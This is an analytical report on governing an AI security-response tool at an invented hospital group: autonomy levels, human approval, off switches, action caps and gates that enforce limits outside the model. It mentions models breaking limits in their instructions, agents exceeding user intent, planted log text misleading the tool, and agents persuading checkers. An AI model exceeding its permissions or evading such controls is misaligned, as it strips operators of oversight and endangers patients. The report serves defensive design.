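A permission table reflects the evidence available when it was written. The agencies recommend graduated autonomy, which means giving an agent more independence in steps and withdrawing it after failures. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of autonomy for security teams, from manual to fully autonomous, and matches them to the complexity and risk of each task.

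The invented group gives the tool more independence in four steps. The tool first records what it would do, then proposes actions for approval, then acts alone while an analyst watches, and finally acts alone at any hour. Each row of the table moves through these steps separately, because a good record on quarantining files is no evidence of how well the tool will handle servers.

To move a row up, the group requires enough proposals for the whole confidence interval to lie above the threshold. Isolating laptops meets this easily, since 36 of 130 proposals were right, which gives an interval of about 21% to 36%, against a threshold of 6%. The interval is reliable only if the proposals are independent, so the group also checks how many separate causes they came from. Staff must also have undone the action in a drill within the time the assessment allows.

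*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) criticises a practitioner's simpler test, which is to give an agent more control once people approve about 95% of its actions without changes. The proposal included no measurements to support the 95% figure. An approval rate also depends on the reviewer, since someone who approves everything will produce a rate of 100%. The book advises against giving the agent more control if approvals and reversals of its actions both rise.

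The tool may never qualify this way to take rare actions alone. Suppose its true precision on the patient-records server were 50%, above the 37.5% it needs. The group would need about 120 proposals to have an 80% chance of showing that precision exceeds 37.5%. At eight server proposals a month, that would take 15 months even if all of them concerned this server. Any model update in that time would restart the count.

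The group would do better to make the action less costly. If it built and tested a way to restore the server automatically, and this cut *C* from £150,000 to £30,000, the threshold would fall to 11%. The group could then rely on much weaker evidence.

The agent can ask for more control, but it should not judge whether to grant the request. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires supporting evidence, such as protected logs, hidden tests or human review, which the agent cannot approve by itself. Under *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for supervising agents, a person must also authorise each promotion on the record, while demotion is automatic when quality drops.

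Withdrawing control should be quick because the cost of being too cautious for a day is usually small. The invented group moves an action back to human approval when:

- the tool takes an action the table doesn't allow, or reports one inaccurately;
- precision over the last month falls below the threshold;
- staff reverse the tool's actions unusually often, a warning sign that *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) also uses for agents that run networks;
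- the vendor changes the model;
- the method for undoing the action stops working;
- any member of the security team asks for it, without needing a manager's approval, as *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, recommends.

An attacker could exploit this list by provoking a few obvious errors on a Friday evening, leading the group to withdraw control from the tool and respond more slowly all weekend. The group should therefore have someone on call whenever it withdraws control, and treat a sudden run of errors as a possible sign of attack.

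### Are the limits too strict to stop a fast attack?

Waiting for approval can also lead to a level 4 outcome, because ransomware may reach the drug charts before anyone answers the request. The survivability rule prevents the tool from causing such an outcome on its own, but it can't stop an attacker from causing one.

Ghanem answers the objection about speed by having people decide in advance. An accountable person defines a set of actions that the tool may take immediately, and each must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. If an action falls outside the set and can't wait for approval, the tool may not take it. Ghanem would let a tool isolate a working server without approval if the server can be restored automatically and staff have tested the restoration. The agencies' ban on unapproved high-impact actions is stricter where the server is vital, though their guidance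 is mainly about agents built on language models.

If all eight server proposals in the invented group's trial had concerned the patient-records server, letting the tool act alone would have saved £250,000 on the one real attack and cost £1,050,000 on the seven mistakes. The group was right to wait for approval, but waiting still lost it £250,000. Faster approval could have saved at most £250,000 that month, so the group can compare that figure with the cost of another night analyst.

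A tool that acts sooner isn't necessarily less accurate. In Barnes's tests, GPT-5.2 took its first response action at about step 4 of 15 and acted in every run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about step 11 and took no response action in 37.5% of runs. But the two models had almost the same ratio of wrong actions to right ones. The slower model seems to have avoided mistakes largely by acting less often, so telling a tool to wait longer may not make it more precise.

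For attacks that people can describe in advance, a fixed playbook may give the group speed without an AI model's unpredictability. The NCSC's short version of the May guidance, reprinted by New Business, tells organisations to consider whether they need AI or could automate the process in a lower-risk way. In *AI Should Guide, Not Decide*, Davis, an AI security researcher at Cisco, recommends fixed automation for well-defined tasks, with safeguards where mistakes could do serious harm. He would use AI only to advise on decisions that depend heavily on context and have major consequences. He gives the example of an AI system that mistakes urgent maintenance during an outage for an attack and disables critical accounts.

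Suppose the invented group puts a bait file on the patient-records server, and no program has any reason to touch that file. A playbook could isolate the server if something encrypts the file, but only after checking that the second records server has taken over. This narrow condition would miss many attacks, but it should rarely cause a false alarm. Text planted by an attacker could not stop the playbook from responding to the encryption, although an intruder who found the bait file could trigger the playbook on purpose.

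Both rules also apply to playbooks. The group still has to measure the playbook's precision and work out its worst case, since a faulty playbook can isolate a server just as an AI agent can. The group also has to maintain the playbook as its systems change. ASD's ACSC (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, warns executives that platforms that run playbooks are not "set and forget" tools.

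A playbook can't cover an attack that nobody foresaw. For those attacks, the group lets the AI tool isolate laptops and block unfamiliar addresses at once, which may slow the intruder, but leaves decisions about the servers to a person. If the intruder is already on the drug-chart server at three in the morning, the hospital's safety depends on how quickly that person answers.

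## How operators can intervene, and whether they can do it in time

Under the permission table, staff at the invented hospital group approve dangerous actions before the tool takes them. If the tool goes wrong, they stop its other actions or repair their effects. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend building human control into every stage of an agent's work, including ways to interrupt the agent while it works and to reverse its actions afterwards.

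### Eight ways to intervene

The table runs from the earliest intervention to the last resort. The times are estimates for the invented group.

| Intervention | What it needs | Time | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve beforehand | An analyst on duty, with evidence to judge from | Up to 20 minutes for a full check | The analyst approves without checking, or nobody answers |
| Cancel within a delay | A warning that reaches someone before the action starts | The length of the delay, such as 10 minutes | Nobody sees the warning, or an intruder uses the delay |
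| Pause the tool | A control that stops new actions but keeps the console working | 4 minutes | Commands already sent still run |
| Exclude a system | The system's correct name in the tool's inventory | 5 minutes | The exclusion stays for years, and an intruder hides there |
| Undo an action | A reliable record of what the tool did, and a way to reach the machine | 5 minutes for a file, 90 for a server, 50 hours to visit all the laptops | The tool repeats the action |
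| Revoke credentials | An administrator's account that doesn't depend on the tool | 10 minutes | Open sessions continue, or staff lose the console too |
| Shut the tool off | A prepared way to stop the tool and cut its connections | 4 minutes | Isolated computers stay isolated, and attacks go unanswered |
| Take over by hand | Enough staff who still know how | Hours or days | There are too many alerts, or staff are out of practice |

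With a delay, the tool might announce that it will isolate an office laptop in ten minutes unless someone objects. This helps only if a person can see the warning, decide and cancel in that time, and it also gives a real intruder ten more minutes. If nobody answers, the tool acts, whereas in an approval system the request should lapse. The agencies want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, so the group should not use a delay for any action listed in its table as requiring approval.

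Pausing is usually the best first response to a fault, because the tool keeps recording and staff can still use its console to release computers. The group should ask the vendor whether a pause also cancels commands waiting to be delivered. If it doesn't, a laptop that was asleep during the fault might wake an hour later and isolate itself. Staff should also pause the tool before undoing any of its actions, because it will probably repeat them if the evidence hasn't changed.

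Excluding a server stops the tool from isolating it repeatedly, but staff have to remember to remove the exclusion. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exception. They added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% remain in force after three years. Many exceptions depended on a file's name or location, and an ordinary program could satisfy 64.1% of those by using a suitable filename.

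These exceptions affect alerts rather than response actions, but exclusions from a response tool could easily build up in the same way. Someone adds one to stop a nuisance, and nobody is responsible for removing it. The invented group gives every exclusion an owner and a one-week time limit.

Revoking credentials is the right response when an intruder may be using them. According to Turner, the NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and, where possible, credentials that expire quickly. If the tool has its own identity, staff can cancel its access without locking out another program. They also have to end its open sessions.

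### The time test

An intervention prevents serious harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to serious harm

Suppose a fault makes the invented group's tool isolate laptops at 500 a minute. The first calls from the wards reach the security team after 6 minutes. The analyst needs another 5 minutes to decide that the tool is at fault, because a hospital losing its laptops looks much like a hospital under attack, and in an attack mass isolation might be the right response. Logging in and stopping the tool takes 4 more minutes. The analyst therefore stops the tool after 15 minutes, but it has already isolated all 4,000 laptops after 8 minutes.

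Faster staff alone would not solve this. If the analyst decided instantly, the total response would still take 10 minutes. Even if she also noticed the fault immediately, the tool would isolate 2,000 laptops during the 4 minutes she needs to stop it, and visiting those would take 20 technicians 25 hours. With a 15-minute response, the damage would stay within about 100 laptops only if the tool isolated no more than six or seven a minute, so the group has to slow the tool as well as respond faster.

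The test's result depends on the fault. In the next table, serious harm means level 4 on the group's scale. The times for the first three faults run from the wrongful action until people can work again.

| Fault | Time staff need | Time to serious harm | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool blocks the firm that sends scan reports | 30 minutes | 2 hours | Yes |
| The tool isolates the patient-records server | 90 minutes | 4 hours | Yes |
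| The tool isolates the drug-chart server | 90 minutes | 1 hour | No |
| The tool isolates 500 laptops a minute | 15 minutes | Less than 8 minutes | No |

A single mistaken action on the drug-chart server would breach the limit, because staff cannot repair the damage in time. The group can protect that server only by stopping such an action before it happens, which is why its permission table requires approval. If the group could restore the server in 40 minutes, staff could still correct a bad approval in time.

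Once people know a tool, they often prefer watching it work to approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a study by the AI company Anthropic of people using its coding agent. Experienced users let the agent proceed without step-by-step approval, but interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. The longest sessions ran for more than forty minutes, which gives a user time to notice a problem, but an analyst watching a tool that can isolate 500 laptops a minute doesn't have that time.

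### What an off switch can and cannot do

In its August 2026 advice, the NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately. Turner reports that, besides stopping the agent's own process, organisations may need controls that quickly restrict its network access and cut its connection to the underlying model. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) similarly reports that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull."

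The invented group therefore has to find out where its tool runs. If the vendor sends commands from its own data centre, stopping a program at the hospital may not stop them. A firewall rule could block the vendor's commands to laptops on the wards, but a laptop at a consultant's home would still receive them. The group needs an off switch at the vendor's end as well as one it controls, and it should measure how long each takes to stop the tool.

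An off switch works well against a slow fault. If the tool wrongly isolates one laptop a minute, staff can stop it after 15 laptops. In the fast fault, the same switch saves none of the 4,000. Switching the tool off also doesn't undo what it has already done, and shutting it off completely may remove the only way to release isolated computers remotely. While the tool is off, it doesn't act against real attacks. Shutting down the AI model also doesn't stop an intruder who has stolen the tool's credentials.

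An automatic off switch would avoid the delay while people notice a problem and decide what to do. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. But in a hospital, an intruder could trigger such a shutdown by provoking errors, just as they could exploit the group's rules for withdrawing control.

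### Whether people check what they approve

Requiring approval gives operators time to intervene, because nothing happens until a person agrees. But people may approve actions without looking at them. Much of the recent data on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. It used to ask users for permission by default before running a command, but in August 2026 Anthropic began to replace these requests with an automated checker on several of its plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gave the figure as 97%.

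A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans when asked to approve a whole plan, so they can say no. To test whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The automated checker blocked the same command in 937 cases, or 89%.

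Having the testers review commands after the checker would have added very little protection. The testers caught only six (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker missed, compared with about 15% of those it caught. Six is a small number, but the difference suggests that people and software may miss the same things. An organisation that uses both safeguards should not multiply their miss rates as if they were independent.

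Anthropic sells the checker and used these results to justify making it the default. The testers were not security analysts and were working on other people's code, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to working infrastructure. In an earlier Anthropic test, the checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted.

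Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People with a stake in the work seem less prone to it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of this bias and four without. Those four had all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine had used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks or knowledge of them. Security analysts may therefore do better than Anthropic's testers.

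Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing agent had mixed results. It compared 56 security analysts who saw the agent's verdicts with 52 who worked without the agent. Each analyst reviewed 25 emails, including one harmless email that the agent had labelled malicious and one malicious email that it had labelled harmless.

| Analyst's mistake | Without the agent | With the agent's wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
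| Called the harmless email malicious | 48% | 54% |
| Called the malicious email harmless | 17% | 46% |

The agent's false reassurance made analysts far more likely to miss an attack, so the invented group can't expect its analysts to catch many of the attacks that the tool dismisses. The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, and Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the agent's verdicts of "malicious" without question. But each group had only about fifty analysts, and by a rough calculation the increase could plausibly be as large as about 25 percentage points.

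The 54% matters to the invented group even if the agent did nothing to raise it. A proposal to isolate a server resembles a verdict that an email is malicious, and reviewers who accept 54% of the wrong ones are slightly worse than the poor reviewer in the threshold calculation, who passed half. For the patient-records server, review was worth the delay only if reviewers passed fewer than about 22% of wrong proposals. The trial used only five different emails for this test, and another five might have given a very different figure, so the group has to measure its own reviewers.

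Analysts can be much more critical in their everyday work. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent to analysts on a large university's security team. The agent could search logs and draft reports but could not change anything. Six analysts used it on 108 cases over about three months. They kept at least some of its text in 98 cases, but in 34 they deleted the action it recommended and filed the report with no action. A few of those actions may have been unnecessary because someone had already taken them, as happened in two cases that the agent judged malicious.

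Some disagreements arose because the analysts had local knowledge that the agent lacked. In 15 cases, the agent was unsure about a type of connection that hides where traffic is going, and the analysts closed the case as harmless because students at the university often set up such connections. The agent had no tool for finding this out. Banstola and colleagues did not have independent experts check who was right, and the analysts chose which cases to give the agent. The analysts never added an action that the agent had not recommended, so their review could prevent wrongful actions but did not correct missed ones.

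### Reviewing 293 proposals or 10,000 alerts

The university's analysts handled about one such case a day. Many security teams face far more work, and people who receive more alerts than they can deal with start to ignore them, which is known as alert fatigue. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 report by the security vendor Vectra AI, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not act on 67% of them, and said 83% were false. Vectra sells products meant to reduce this burden, but the paper also cites hospital research that found a similar problem, with between 85% and 99.4% of clinical alarms invalid.

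For the invented group, reviewing all 10,000 monthly alerts at 20 minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, the work of some 22 full-time analysts. A single analyst on duty around the clock would receive a new alert every four minutes, and only one in a hundred would be a real attack. Reviewing only the tool's 293 proposals would take about 98 hours. About ten arrive each day, and about one in three is right, so the analyst regularly sees both real attacks and mistakes.

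The permission table reduces the number of requests again, because the tool may now carry out most quarantines, laptop isolations and address blocks on its own. Analysts would still need to approve actions on accounts and servers, for which the tool made 58 proposals in the trial. With a few more for special targets such as laptops in operating theatres, they would receive about two requests a day, few enough to check each one properly.

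Reviewing more alerts can lead to more missed attacks, even when staff have the time. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) compares different amounts of review in a mathematical model. Having analysts review every alert instead of about one in eight cut the chance of acting on a false alarm from 12.6% to 0.7%. But it also cut the chance of detecting an attack from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the model's analysts recognise only 90% of attacks and so dismiss some real ones. That rate stays the same in the model however many alerts they review, though tired analysts would probably do worse.

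The group can use its approval rate as a simple warning sign. In the trial, only 16% of the tool's account proposals and 13% of its server proposals were right. If analysts start approving 60% of the tool's proposals, either the tool has become much more accurate or the analysts have stopped checking.

### What makes review better

Some experimental evidence supports sending people fewer approval requests. Anthropic's testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Part of that drop may be because testers who click through requests quickly are also likely to see more of them. An attacker could exploit the effect by provoking hundreds of requests in one night. The group should therefore treat a sudden flood of requests as an incident and pause the tool instead of asking one analyst to work through them.

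Showing people the evidence rather than the tool's conclusion also seems to help, although an explanation is not the same as evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations made people rely too much on AI. Explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the whole task. At the university, analysts made little use of the agent while it reported search results as text, because they could not tell real results from invented ones without repeating the searches. After the researchers added screenshots of the original pages, the typical share of the agent's draft that reached the final report rose from 50% to 97%.

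That comparison is weak because only three cases came before the change. It also measures how much analysts used the agent's work, and they might also use more of a wrong report if it came with convincing pictures. Anthropic's automated checker uses the same design idea. It sees the user's instructions and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the checker into a bad decision, and found that the checker did worse when it could see them.

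A request to isolate the patient-records server could therefore open with the log entries that triggered it, taken directly from the logging system. The analyst should see these entries alongside what the server does, whether the second server is ready and what maintenance is under way. The tool's own argument can come last.

Rejecting a proposal should be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. If the group's analysts can approve with one click but have to fill in a form to reject, they will approve some wrong proposals simply because rejecting them takes more work.

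Analysts can also decide before they see the tool's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance on the tool. It takes longer, so the group would use it for servers during the day but not for an urgent request at night.

Finally, the group can plant wrong proposals among the real ones and count how many the analysts approve, with separate software blocking any approved action. Anthropic and Bono both used planted errors, which work well as a measurement. If analysts reject 13 planted proposals in a row, the group can be 95% confident that they approve fewer than 22% of them. If they approve one, the group needs 20 in total for the same confidence. Neither study tested whether planting errors makes people more careful afterwards, so the group should not assume that it does unless its own results show it.

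Few of these methods have had a long trial in a working security team. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of 119 publications, concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than their testing in real operations.

### An off switch for the worst conditions

The NCSC wants organisations to be able to stop an agent whenever they detect an incident, but some incidents will take down the network or the login system. The invented group's analysts normally open the tool's console through the hospital network, using the same accounts as everyone else. A fault that isolates every laptop would therefore cut them off from the switch that stops the tool, and a fault that disables accounts could do the same.

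The group therefore keeps two laptops without the tool installed, each with its own mobile connection. Staff use them to log in with the emergency account, which the tool has no permission to disable. The code that confirms the login comes from a small device in the same locked cupboard, because an app on someone's phone may depend on the hospital's systems. The group also keeps paper copies of the instructions, the vendor's emergency number, and an agreed way for staff to prove who they are. Without that identity check, an intruder could phone the vendor and have the hospital's defence switched off.

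Each part adds time, so the group also has to measure how long it takes to stop the tool under these conditions. If fetching the laptop and logging in takes 12 minutes instead of 4, the total rises from 15 minutes to 23.

The person at the screen also needs permission to pause the tool. Turner reports that the NCSC recommends naming the individuals or groups responsible for an agent's activity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the agency's May guidance told organisations to plan for failures, misuse and loss of control. If the night analyst has to spend 20 minutes waking a manager before she may pause the tool, her decision takes 25 minutes instead of 5. The group lets any analyst on duty pause the tool without asking. Pausing it alerts the whole on-call team, so an intruder cannot do so unnoticed, and two people must agree before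 the tool starts acting again.

Even with formal permission to pause the tool, an analyst may hesitate. If she pauses it during what turns out to be a real attack, her mistake is visible, but if she leaves a faulty tool running, people will probably blame the tool. UK Government Communications' *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) says people need time, expertise and the authority or psychological safety to challenge an AI system. It retells the story of a junior pilot who hinted to his captain that the plane was short of fuel but never used the word "emergency", and the plane crashed. The invented group tells its analysts in writing that it will judge a decision to pause by what they knew at the time, even if the pause turns out to be wrong.

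### Keeping the skills to work without the tool

When operators turn the tool off, someone has to do its work. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises UK organisations on physical and personnel security, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Protective Security* that security staff may lose skills where AI tools perform well. It recommends monitoring over-reliance continuously and having tested plans for a tool that gets worse as well as for one that fails completely. Gradual decline is harder to plan for because nothing forces staff to take over.

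NPSA also warns that people may trust a consistently good tool too much and may lose trust in it after an incident. Staff who lose that trust could reject correct proposals, so the group should track the share of correct proposals they reject as well as the share of wrong ones they approve.

NPSA gives no measurements of how fast skills fade, but people may judge their own skills poorly. *Trusting the Tool* cites work in which people who had fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal and learned the least. The university in Banstola and colleagues' study gave its agent only to analysts whom managers considered experienced, all of whom had worked there at least six months. It wanted users who were less likely to overlook wrong information, but the rule also meant that new analysts first learned to investigate by themselves.

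The invented group adopts the same rule. It also has every analyst work one shift a month in which the tool records its proposals but doesn't show them. The analysts investigate the alerts themselves and compare their answers with the tool's at the end of the shift. This keeps them in practice and shows the group whether their skills are declining.

The analysts could not replace the tool completely even with perfect skills. The group gets 10,000 alerts a month, or about 333 a day, and at 20 minutes each they would occupy 14 analysts on eight-hour shifts. The group therefore decides in advance which alerts people will handle when the tool is off. Alerts from the drug-chart, laboratory and blood-fridge servers come first, followed by those from administrators' accounts. Most of the laptop alerts will have to wait, so the group also needs to decide how long it is willing to run the hospital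 that way.

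## Keeping one error from spreading across the organisation

Operators in the invented hospital group need 15 minutes to stop the tool, but a fast fault can isolate all 4,000 laptops in 8 minutes. The group therefore needs limits that take effect before anyone notices a problem, even though each limit will sometimes hold back a correct response.

### Putting the limits outside the AI model

The limits have to be in separate software that every command passes through, because AISI's tests showed that a model may break a limit written in its instructions. Software that only counts isolations doesn't read the logs, so text planted in them can't affect it. Classifiers also need limits set in separate software, because a confidence threshold doesn't help when the classifier is confidently wrong.

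The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend setting constraints that agents cannot override and barring agents from modifying their own privileges. In *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, Perot and Schulman (2018) describe a similar approach at Google for the automation that repairs, installs and retires its machines. Before a program acts on a machine, it sends the machine's identity and the intended action to a separate service. The service checks the rules for that machine and approves or rejects the action, giving a reason either way. It rejects the action if any rule fails, and it records each approval.

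In the invented group, a gate of this kind would sit between the tool and the computers. If the laptops also accepted commands directly from the tool's account, a faulty agent or an intruder could bypass the gate. The gate should therefore hold the credentials for running commands, and the tool should have permission only to send it requests. An intruder who steals the tool's credentials then faces the same limits as the tool. Google made a comparable change for its engineers, who had needed full control of many machines to run most commands. It gave the permissions to an intermediate program, which carried out authorised requests and logged who had requested what.

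The gate's settings can also be wrong. Perot and Schulman propose testing the settings automatically, releasing changes slowly and keeping an emergency button. A hospital that buys a finished product may be unable to add a gate, so it should ask the vendor whether the product's limits run separately from the model, and whether the customer can set and test them.

### Nine safeguards and what they cost

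| Safeguard | Error it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | An action the tool has no reason to take, such as deleting server files | The tool can't help in some situations nobody foresaw |
| Protected list | Wrongly isolating the drug-chart server | An intruder on that server stays connected until a person answers |
| Action cap | One mistake repeated on thousands of laptops | Infected laptops wait during a real outbreak |
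| Automatic expiry | A wrongful block that nobody notices | A correct block may end while the attack continues |
| Staged release of updates | A faulty update reaching every computer at once | Most computers get new protection later |
| Halt at an abnormal rate | A fault that would carry on all night within the hourly cap | An attacker can provoke the halt to stop the tool |
| Second independent check | A confident but wrong decision | Delay, and some correct actions refused |
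| Rejecting malformed or empty inputs | A blank list of targets that software reads as "all" | Some genuine commands fail until staff correct them |
| Chosen safe state | A crashed tool taking down the systems it protects | Either the service or its protection is lost for a time |

The group has already removed the tool's permission to delete files. It can also divide the remaining permissions. If it runs four hospitals with 1,000 laptops each and uses separate credentials for each hospital, someone who steals one set can reach 1,000 laptops instead of 4,000. For high-impact actions, the agencies recommend issuing credentials only when an agent needs them. Both measures give staff more accounts to manage, and a response may stall if the system that issues credentials is down.

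The protected list covers the vital servers, the laptops in operating theatres, the emergency account, the address of the firm that sends scan reports, and the files Windows needs, but it goes out of date. Perot and Schulman describe a script that Google staff used to retire old network switches. After the underlying data changed, the script began to match every device distributing traffic into the company's data centres and marked them all as retired. They kept working only because the change had not been sent to the devices themselves. The hospital could lose its drug-chart server in a similar way if it replaced the server and forgot to add the new machine to the list. The group therefore protects every server unless someone has recorded that no clinical service uses it.

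Expiry limits how long a mistake lasts. The tool's blocks on internet addresses end after an hour, within the clinicians' two-hour limit for scan reports. The group requires a person to approve a second block on the same address within a day, so that an attacker can't provoke one block after another. Laptop isolations end after eight hours unless an analyst has confirmed the attack. The timer runs on the laptop itself so that it still works if the tool is down. The timer would save technicians most of the 50 hours of visits, but an infected laptop will reconnect if nobody looks at the alert in time.

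### What a cap of 20 an hour does

The group lets the tool isolate at most 20 laptops an hour. A runaway fault isolating 500 laptops a minute would reach that limit in under three seconds, and the tool would isolate no more during the 15 minutes operators need to respond. The fault would therefore cut off at most 20 laptops, costing up to £8,000 at £400 each. Without the cap, it would cut off all 4,000. Twenty technicians can visit 20 laptops in 15 minutes.

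The gate should count isolated laptops over the previous 60 minutes. If the count reset on the hour, the tool could isolate 20 laptops at 9:59 and another 20 at 10:00. The group also sets a limit of two laptops per ward, because losing 20 across four hospitals is a nuisance, but 20 on two neighbouring wards might be all those wards have. Perot and Schulman's rules set limits by location too, such as a cap of 1% of one kind of machine per hour in each data centre. They also limit how many machines may be out of use at once, which catches faults that build up slowly.

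A cap alone would still let an unnoticed fault isolate 20 laptops every hour, or 160 in an eight-hour night. The group therefore adds a halt. When the tool reaches the cap, it stops isolating laptops until a person restarts it, and the on-call analyst gets a call. An earlier warning goes out at five isolations in an hour. That rate would be unusual, because the tool proposed only two laptop isolations a day in the trial, excluding the evening of the software update. That evening it proposed 70 wrongful isolations, which would have cost £28,000 without the halt and £8,000 with it.

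Damage can also trigger a halt. Perot and Schulman call this automatic braking, and their example is stopping upgrades to network switches when recent upgrades have broken switches. The hospital could stop isolations when analysts have reversed three of the last five.

These are the group's limits for the three actions that its permission table lets the tool take alone:

| Action | Limits enforced by the gate | Most that one fault can do before a person steps in |
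|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office or ward laptop | 20 an hour, two per ward, then a halt | 20 laptops isolated on at least ten wards or offices |
| Quarantine an ordinary file | The same file on at most 20 laptops, then a halt | 20 laptops lose one program or document |
| Block an unfamiliar internet address | 10 an hour, each for one hour, then a halt | 10 addresses blocked for an hour |

### When a real outbreak needs hundreds of isolations

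The cap could stop the tool from containing a large ransomware attack. If 300 laptops are infected, a tool that stops after isolating 20 leaves the other 280 connected. Kate, a technical director at the NCSC whose surname the interview omits, told BCS interviewer Powell that automated responses will be essential where attacks move faster than people can react. She also said that such systems need careful bounds and appropriate permissions, which leaves open how tight the bounds should be.

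The group can estimate the cost of the cap. Suppose an outbreak infects 10 laptops a minute and the tool detects each one correctly. It reaches the cap after 2 minutes, and the call goes to the analyst at once. She needs 5 minutes to decide that the outbreak is real and 1 minute to raise the limit. By then, 60 more laptops are waiting. The group earlier estimated the loss from waiting for approval at £6,000 per laptop, so the cap costs the group at most £360,000.

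A runaway fault without the cap would cost at least £1.6 million. On these numbers, the cap is worth having unless such outbreaks are more than about four times as common as runaway faults, but the group has not measured either rate. The result also depends heavily on how quickly the analyst answers. If nobody answers for 20 minutes at night, 200 laptops are waiting and the cost rises to £1.2 million.

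There are several ways to reduce this cost:

- Raise the cap for a limited time. Google's service lets staff override its rules, for example to install an urgent patch faster, but each override has a maximum duration and then ends by itself. The hospital's analyst could allow 500 isolations for the next half hour.
- Use one larger action. A prepared firewall rule can cut a whole ward or site off from the rest of the network with a single command. This does more damage if it is wrong, so a person has to order it.
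- Let separate evidence raise the cap. If something encrypts the bait files on several laptops, the gate could allow 200 isolations instead of 20. An intruder who found the bait files could raise the limit deliberately, so it still needs a ceiling.

An attacker could also use up the cap on purpose by provoking 20 isolations in the finance offices before releasing ransomware on the wards. Separate caps for each hospital and the warning at five isolations make this harder.

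If ransomware could reach every laptop in two minutes, it would spread before the analyst could stop it, with or without the cap. Removing the cap might save some laptops, but only if the tool detected the attack almost immediately. The group would get more protection from dividing its network in advance so that malware on one ward couldn't reach the others.

### Why a second look by the same model adds little

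Suppose two checks each miss 20% of the tool's wrongful proposals. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same proposal 20% × 20% = 4% of the time. But if they always miss the same ones, the second check adds nothing and 20% still get through. In general,

share that both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

In the trial, the tool wrongly proposed isolating 94 laptops. About 4 of those proposals would get through two checks that fail independently. About 11 would get through if the second check missed 60% of the errors the first had missed, and about 19 would if the two checks were identical.

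Two checks by the same AI model are far from independent. The model's output varies a little between runs, so a second run may catch a random slip. But both runs have the same training and therefore the same blind spots, and text that an attacker plants to mislead one may well mislead the other. The agencies recommend approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by a person as well for high-stakes ones. If all the agents use one model, they may all approve an action because they make the same mistake.

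Using a different model for the second check helps less if both models rely on the same evidence. If the inventory still lists the drug-chart server as a test machine, two unrelated models will both classify isolating it as harmless. A better second check, which need not involve AI, would use a different source of evidence, for example by checking the network equipment to see whether any ward is using the server at that moment.

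### Three errors that spread

CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and Google have each published an account of a failure in which one error spread across a huge number of machines. None of these failures came from an AI model misjudging an attack, but a wrong command from an AI model would travel through the same kinds of channels. How far an error spreads depends on where the command or file carrying it can go.

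**CrowdStrike, July 2024.** CrowdStrike's protective software runs partly inside the core of Windows, where a crash brings down the whole computer. The company regularly sends it files of new detection rules. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes these rules as separate from the company's AI detection and traces the failure as follows:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20.
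2. The tests missed this, partly because the test rules and the first released rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to look at it.
3. On 19 July, the company released two more rules, one of which needed a particular value in the 21st input. A validation program approved them, because it also expected 21 inputs.
4. Computers that received the file looked for a 21st value, read past the end of the list in memory and crashed.

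More than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The number of connected computers did not return to about 99% of its earlier level until 29 July.

Three safeguards were missing. The software on each computer did not reject a rule that required more inputs than the software supplied. The validation program relied on the same wrong number as the definition, so it was not an independent check. And the company did not release the file in stages, which would have confined the crashes to the first group of computers. Speed was hardly essential, since the update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, as CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains.

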